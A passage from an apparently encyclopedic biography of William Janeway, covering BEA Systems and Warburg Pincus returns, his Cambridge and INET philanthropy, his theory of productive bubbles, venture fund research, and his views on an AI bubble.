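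BEA went public in April 1997. Tech Monitor reported that it sold 5 million shares at $6, which closed the first day at $6.25. Janeway told Rational Reminder that the hoped-for price was $12 but that the offering fell on the market's worst day of the year. His memory is unreliable here, since the worst day of 1997 came in October. At $12, 5 million shares would have raised $60 million, but BEA's January filing had registered at most $40.25 million of stock. BEA may have raised its target between January and April, or at first planned to sell fewer shares.

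In July BEA sold more shares at $18. Janeway says it sold the same number each time, so the average price was the $12 they had wanted. In the company history *BEA Systems, Inc*, Bianco puts the proceeds of each offering at $150 million. That cannot be right for April, when 5 million shares at $6 would have brought in only $30 million.

Janeway's 2003 slides described a public offering as "nice" to have but not something a fully funded company needs. BEA's accounts suggest that it did need one, because it had almost no cash and owed Novell large payments. That would explain why it went ahead with the offering at $6 a share. Warburg Pincus could probably have funded BEA for longer, but only by investing well beyond the original $50 million.

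By 1998 companies wanted customers to place orders over the web, a use Tuxedo's designers had not planned for. The start-up WebLogic made an application server, which is software that runs the programs behind a website. When a shopper clicks "buy", the server runs the code that checks inventory, takes the order and returns a confirmation page. BEA bought WebLogic in September 1998. BEA Systems' *Agreement and Plan of Reorganization* provided for payment in BEA's common stock. Bianco values the payment at $192 million, while Janeway remembers it as $150 million.

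BEA lost $51.6 million that financial year on sales of $289 million, and would have struggled to buy WebLogic with cash. Janeway recalls that the stock market valued BEA at about $1 billion by then. At that valuation, WebLogic's owners received about a sixth of the combined company. BEA's high share price let it buy what its earnings could not pay for, a possibility Janeway had pointed out in 1991. The deal later informed his theory of productive bubbles.

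### Selling in the boom

Warburg Pincus owned more than half of BEA after the first offering, according to Janeway. The fund could not sell a stake that large all at once without driving down the price, so it passed its shares to its limited partners in stages as the price rose, and each partner could decide whether to sell. The $6.5 billion that Janeway reports is the value of those shares when the fund handed them over. A limited partner who kept them through the crash ended up with much less.

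Janeway and Vogelstein saw a warning in BEA's price chart, which resembled that of RCA, the radio company that was the leading technology stock of the 1920s, between 1926 and 1929. Janeway knew from his thesis about the crash that followed. Between 1998 and 2000, they sold or distributed most of Janeway's technology holdings.

An investor may see from a chart like RCA's that a price will collapse but have little idea when. Someone who sold RCA in early 1928 would have been right about the bubble but missed most of the rise. Distributing BEA's shares in stages dealt with this problem because nobody had to predict when the price would peak.

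Timing accounts for a large part of the result. Computerworld's *E-commerce strategy pays off for BEA* (1999) reported a share price of $81.75 that November, up from a low of $8.69 a year earlier. The price had risen to 9.4 times that low, while BEA's sales grew by 61 percent in its financial year, so investors were paying nearly six times as much for each dollar of sales. WebLogic had improved BEA's prospects, which justified some of this increase but surely not most of it. Even without the boom, BEA would have been a very good investment. At the end of 1997 Warburg Pincus's stake was already worth about $500 million, roughly ten times what the firm had paid.

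Warburg Pincus did not sell all its BEA shares before the crash. It still held 23.5 million, or 6.07 percent of the company, at the end of 2000, according to its *Amendment No. 4 to Schedule 13G*, a filing with the American securities regulator. It reported a similar holding three years later in its *Amendment No. 6 to SC13G*, and still had 11.8 million shares in May 2005.

The $54 million investment became $6.5 billion, about 120 times the original amount. If all the money had gone in on one day and come out six years later, the return would have been about 122 percent a year. But it went in over more than a year and came out over several. If the average dollar stayed in for four years, the annual return would be about 231 percent. Both rates are before deducting the partners' share of the profits, so the limited partners received less.

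### Losses and outside evidence

BEA's filings confirm most of the amount Warburg Pincus invested, but the $6.5 billion it received is Janeway's figure. That figure is plausible, because he puts BEA's peak market value at $25 billion, and a firm that began with more than half the shares could well have distributed about a quarter of that. Institutional Investor's *Native Intelligence* named BEA and VERITAS among the hugely profitable early investments for which Warburg Pincus was best known.

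Buyouts Insider's *Warburg Pincus wraps 5 billion giant* gives a more mixed picture of the firm. When Warburg Pincus raised a fund in 1995, it had to cut its share of the profits to 15 percent because an earlier fund had done poorly. By 1998 it had recovered enough to raise $5 billion, after returning the same amount to investors in the three years before it began fundraising. Those years preceded the big gains on BEA. Because the firm invested in many industries, neither the weak fund nor the recovery is strong evidence about Janeway's own investing.

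*The road to BEA* describes some stumbling in Janeway's first investments at the firm. WebGain, which closed in 2002, was a clearer failure. BEA and Warburg Pincus set up the company in late 1999 to sell tools for Java programmers, and it paid $75 million for part of Symantec's business. According to ESJ's *VisualCafe Acquired by Company to be Named Later* (2000), it had no chief executive yet and hardly any managers. The Dutch magazine Computable reported that BEA held only a minority stake in WebGain, so Warburg Pincus probably carried most of the risk.

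WebGain belongs in Janeway's record because he sat on BEA's board and had built the practice that was BEA's partner in the deal. The plan, much like BEA's, was to buy existing software and build a company around it, but this time the partners bought near the top of the market and without an experienced team in place. The size of the loss is unclear, but even losing the whole $75 million would have amounted to little more than 1 percent of the reported proceeds from BEA.

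### Later roles

Janeway was vice chairman of Warburg Pincus from 2001 to 2006. During that time he was also a director of Nuance Communications, the speech-recognition company, according to CERF, a Cambridge finance research fund that he helped run. Warburg Pincus had invested in Nuance, but Primack (2013), in *Exclusive tech investor leaves Warburg Pincus*, listed the investment among the deals of a younger colleague, Patrick Severson. Janeway stayed on at the firm as a senior adviser, and Warburg Pincus' *Bill Janeway* page now gives his title as special limited partner.

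## Return to Cambridge, the Institute for New Economic Thinking and later writing

Janeway first returned to economics as a donor, while still vice chairman of Warburg Pincus. In 2001 he and his wife, Weslie, gave Cambridge $10 million to set up the Cambridge Endowment for Research in Finance (CERF) at the university's business school, then called the Judge Institute of Management. It was the school's largest gift since Paul Judge founded it with £8 million in 1990, according to *Donation fuels Cambridge's research ambitions*, a report on the trade website Risk.net.

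CERF's first programme was to study how interest rates, exchange rates and taxes affect the risks that individual firms take, and how those risks affect the economy as a whole. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Janeway said that the internet bubble, repeated crises in emerging markets and the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had shown the need for such work. Lord Eatwell, CERF's acting director, was president of Queens' College and an adviser to Warburg Pincus, so Janeway's academic and investing careers overlapped at CERF from the start. The couple later gave CERF a second $10 million, shortly before the university launched a fundraising campaign that Janeway co-chaired.

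The Janeways moved to England in 2006, according to Cambridge Network's *Major gift for Cambridge Economics research*. Weslie Janeway studied genetics at the university and joined a stem-cell laboratory. William Janeway has said that they arrived just in time for the financial crisis to confirm the three lessons he had learned as a student at Cambridge. The University of Cambridge article about their gifts calls him one of the few people who saw the crash of 2008 coming, but cites no forecast. The evidence for his judgement is better before the crash of 2000, when he was selling technology shares.

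### How Janeway became a co-founder of INET

Janeway came across the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in a full-page Financial Times advertisement for INET's launch event at King's College, Cambridge. INET funds economic research that departs from the mainstream. In his 2021 speech at the Janeway Institute, he described INET as "a new outfit that I'd never heard of". He knew the journalism of its chairman, Anatole Kaletsky, and got in touch. Kaletsky introduced him to Rob Johnson, INET's president.

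At the same event in 2021, the university's vice-chancellor said that Janeway had co-founded the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), as many short biographies do. INET's own timeline shows how both statements can be true. In 2009 the financier George Soros met Johnson, Kaletsky, the economist Roman Frydman and 25 others in Bedford, New York, and INET started that year with $50 million from Soros. Janeway joined the board in 2011, according to his curriculum vitae, and the timeline says he became a co-founder in 2012 "with a $25M gift". Jim Balsillie, long the co-chief executive of the company behind the BlackBerry phone, had become a co-founder a year earlier with a gift of the same size. INET evidently used "co-founder" for its largest early donors, including Janeway, who did not help to start it.

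INET announced the gift at its 2012 conference in Berlin, along with two other pledges. Its board promised to raise $75 million over the next eight to nine years, and Soros committed another $50 million, bringing the total to $150 million. According to INET, Kaletsky joked that Janeway, as a venture capitalist, had achieved "six-to-one leverage". That ratio includes the Janeways' own money, so each dollar they gave was meant to bring in five from others. The board had yet to find donors for its $75 million, half of the total.

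### From a grant to an endowment

Janeway thought Cambridge was a good place for INET to influence economics. He introduced Johnson to Hamid Sabourian, who chaired the economics faculty, and over about 18 months its members agreed on a research proposal. They wanted to study networks, the effects of economic policy on the real economy, behaviour under uncertainty, and financial market data. INET paid for the work, and the Cambridge-INET Institute opened in 2012. Janeway was involved on both sides of the grant, since he had brought the applicants to INET and sat on its board.

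In June 2015 the Cambridge Faculty of Economics (2015) announced a further gift of $27 million (£17.5 million) from the couple. It was to fund a Janeway Professorship of Financial Economics, with a fellowship at Pembroke College, and a permanent fund for young researchers, visitors and conferences. Janeway wanted to reunite economics with finance, which had become a separate discipline after he left Cambridge. With the money for CERF, this brought the couple's announced gifts to the university to $47 million, not counting the $25 million for INET.

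The Janeway Institute replaced Cambridge-INET in October 2021, with the couple as its main funders. In the University of Cambridge's *New Janeway Institute to transform economic research* (2021), the institute's director, Vasco Carvalho, explained that an endowment gives researchers more freedom than a grant, which requires them to deliver what they promised at the start even if more important questions come up. An endowment keeps its capital invested and spends part of the return. If it pays out 4 percent a year, $25 million provides $1 million annually for whatever the institute then chooses to study. Janeway's line of equity had a similar purpose but offered less certainty, because BEA's investor could still refuse the next payment.

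### Teaching and honours

Janeway was a visiting lecturer at Princeton in 2012 and again in 2014–2015, according to his curriculum vitae, and became an affiliated member of the Cambridge economics faculty in 2013. The Cambridge Faculty of Economics lists him as teaching a master's course on venture capital.

On Rational Reminder in 2022, he described research from the course on whether venture capitalists improve companies or merely choose good ones. Economists compare companies that received venture capital with companies that didn't but looked similar beforehand. On average, the venture-backed companies hire faster, file more patents, and have their patents cited more often by later ones. Janeway concludes that the investors do improve companies. But economists can match companies only on what they can measure, and investors also choose founders for qualities that aren't in the data, so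 some of the difference may still come from good choices.

He is now a Distinguished Affiliated Professor, according to Pembroke College's *Dr William (Bill) Janeway* page. He also chairs the Social Science Research Council, a New York research organisation whose board he joined in 2001, and its *William Janeway* page lists him as interim co-president. Pembroke made him an honorary fellow, and in 2009 the university gave him and his wife a medal for outstanding philanthropy. CSaP's *Dr William H Janeway* lists him as a holder of the CBE, a British honour, and The Org's *William H. Janeway* describes it as honorary, as is usual for foreign citizens.

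### The three-player game

Janeway published *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* in 2012. The first half describes his career, and the second is about who pays for new technology when nobody can know what it will earn. A careful investor cannot reliably calculate a return under such radical uncertainty, so Janeway argues that the money has to come from people who don't rely on that calculation. Governments pay for research for purposes such as defence or health, and speculators pay to build the technology on a large scale because they expect to sell their shares at a higher price.

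In the book's introduction, Janeway describes a "three-player game" between the state, the market economy and financial capitalism. The market economy produces and exchanges goods, and works best when it is regular and predictable. Financial capitalists make money from disruption, such as by backing a new product that ruins an old one. The state makes the rules for both, but businesses and financiers constantly try to bend those rules in their favour. Janeway compares the game to the three-body problem in physics, in which three objects that attract one another may never settle into a stable pattern.

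In *What I Learned by Doing Capitalism*, slides for a lecture at the London School of Economics, Janeway (2012) used a passage from Keynes on the stock market to explain how a bubble gets things built. Suppose a railway costs £1 million to build. If investors would pay only £800,000 for the finished line, nobody builds it. If a boom raises that price to £1.5 million, promoters can build the line, sell the shares and keep £500,000, even if few passengers ever use it. When the boom ends, the shareholders lose money, but the line is still there.

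British railways are Janeway's first example of such a productive bubble. As he explains in Noema's *Productive Bubbles*, Parliament let railway companies take land in return for compensation and limited shareholders' losses to the money they had invested. In the manias of the 1830s and 1840s, speculators paid for an enormous amount of track, including competing routes that ruined one another.

The state did more for the internet. The US Defense Department paid for much of the early research and bought microchips before they were cheap or reliable enough for ordinary customers. Its orders gave manufacturers the experience to bring costs down. In the late 1990s investors financed far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and much of it lay unused until services such as Netflix came along. In *The Practitioner's Tale*, a review of the book in strategy+business, the journalist David Warsh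 calls BEA a perfect example of the game. The company combined Unix software from AT&T, a former monopoly, with a market that government research had helped to create, and its investors sold in a bubble.

Janeway judges a bubble by what investors buy and how much they borrow to buy it. The housing bubble before 2008 was financed heavily with debt and added little to the economy's productive capacity, and its collapse brought down banks. The internet bubble left behind useful networks, and its collapse did much less damage because it was financed mostly with shares.

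The book also distinguishes "Schumpeterian waste", the cost of failed research and failed companies, from "Keynesian waste", the loss from leaving people and machines idle. Janeway argues that people who demand strict efficiency from governments reject Schumpeterian waste but tolerate Keynesian waste, and so get less innovation and more unemployment.

In 2012 Janeway had warned that American politics was undermining the state's role in the economy. The 2018 edition adds that the digital revolution, which the state had paid to start, was making this worse. In Kirkus Reviews' summary of the argument, digital technology increased inequality, the resulting social strain turned people against governments, and weakened governments may be unable to finance a green economy. According to the publisher, Cambridge University Press, Janeway also saw an opening for China to take the lead in innovation.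 The concluding chapter is called "The Dark Side of the Three-Player Game". Kirkus admired the book but found some of its prose "needlessly turgid".

### What venture funds earned

Before the book appeared, Janeway and the finance scholar M. D. McKenzie studied the returns of 205 American venture funds. They published the main results in 2011 in *Venture Capital Funds and the Public Equity Market*. The average fund earned 47 percent a year and the median fund 24 percent. A few funds with very high returns raised the average. The top tenth averaged 215 percent, and the rest averaged 27 percent.

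Their main finding was that these returns depended heavily on the market for initial public offerings. When conditions for selling shares were poor, the average fund earned 19 percent a year and the median fund 9 percent. In the best conditions, the figures were 106 and 76 percent. Better companies may explain some of the difference, since investors are keener to buy shares when good companies are on offer. But it is hard to believe that the companies improved enough to explain all of it. BEA's rise in 1999 shows how far a boom could lift the price of a single investment.

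McKenzie and Janeway also calculated what investors would have received from putting the same money into the NASDAQ index, which is mostly technology shares. They divided each fund's payments by that amount, so a result of 1 means that the fund matched the index. The median was 1.00. The mean was 1.59, but it fell to 1.02 without the top tenth of funds and to 0.88 without the top fifth. Most investors would have done about as well in a fund that tracked the index, and they could have sold at any time.

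This seems inconsistent with the annual returns, which had a median of 24 percent for the venture funds and only 15 percent for the equivalent NASDAQ investment. The likely reason is that the same gain produces a higher annual rate when it is earned faster. A fund that turns $1 into $1.50 in six months has earned 125 percent a year, but its investors have gained only 50 cents.

### The case against good bubbles

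Janeway knew that most economists and historians disagreed with him about bubbles. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2012, he said that his view "cuts against the bulk of the literature" (Janeway (2012), in *Reasoning about Rationality*). The railways are a difficult example for him. The economist Tim Harford reports that the bubble historians William Quinn, John Turner and Andrew Odlyzko are less positive about them (Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*). Janeway himself recommends Odlyzko's railway research. Investors in the 1830s did well in the end, but the mania of the 1840s ended in disaster for its investors.

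In the same debate, the Reuters column *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble* (2025) argues that the railway mania misdirected capital and contributed to the banking crisis of 1847. The claim about the banking crisis is more damaging to Janeway's argument, because he says the railway bubble did limited harm as it was financed with shares rather than debt. But buyers of railway shares typically paid a small deposit and owed the rest when the company asked for it. Thousands of shareholders could therefore need cash at once, much as borrowers do when lenders call in their loans.

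Janeway's reply, on Rational Reminder, is that innovation proceeds by trial and error and is wasteful however people pay for it. When the bubble burst, he added, "nobody tore up the railroad tracks". That is a good answer to anyone who counts only the investors' losses, but it doesn't show that Britain needed a bubble to get its railways. His own book gives the American interstate highways as an example of a network that a government planned and paid for. In 2021 he said only that the infrastructure would have been "immensely difficult to build otherwise", which is easier to defend than the "necessity" of bubbles in the title of his Toronto lecture.

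The theory is also of limited use during a boom. Janeway says that people can recognise a productive bubble in hindsight, and recognising any bubble does not tell an investor when it will burst. According to *Bitcoins, Unicorns, and Why All Bubbles Aren't Created Equal* (Lessin, 2018), he saw a bubble in private technology companies in February 2018. By his figures, investors put $335 billion into such companies in 2021, much of it at very high prices.

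### Artificial intelligence

In his Rebellion Research interview, from 2018 or soon after, Janeway doubted that the machine learning of the time would lead to artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people in all kinds of intellectual work. He thought it worked well for recognising physical objects and for games with fixed rules. Elsewhere, he said, meaning depends on context, which people have to negotiate. AI has since gone far beyond those uses. Producing original work in mathematics and programming still resembles a game with fixed rules, since a computer can often check the result, but the same models also do open-ended research and office work.

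In *Pinpointing The AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals*, a November 2025 essay for the commentary site Project Syndicate, Janeway (2025) asked whether AI companies could make a profit. Models and data centres are expensive to build, but each additional answer costs little. If several models are equally good, competition pushes prices towards that small cost and nobody recovers the original investment. He also argued that checking AI-written code could use up the time it saved.

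Businesses have since paid readily for coding tools, according to *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026). But many have capped their spending or begun using cheaper Chinese models, which is consistent with Janeway's argument about prices. At the end of the essay, which FA Magazine (2025) reprinted, he wrote that an early crash might prevent companies from building data centres that nobody would use. He expected a truly productive bubble only years after the current one had cooled. By late November 2026, technology shares had been falling for weeks, and the stock market debut of the AI company Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, had not reversed the decline.
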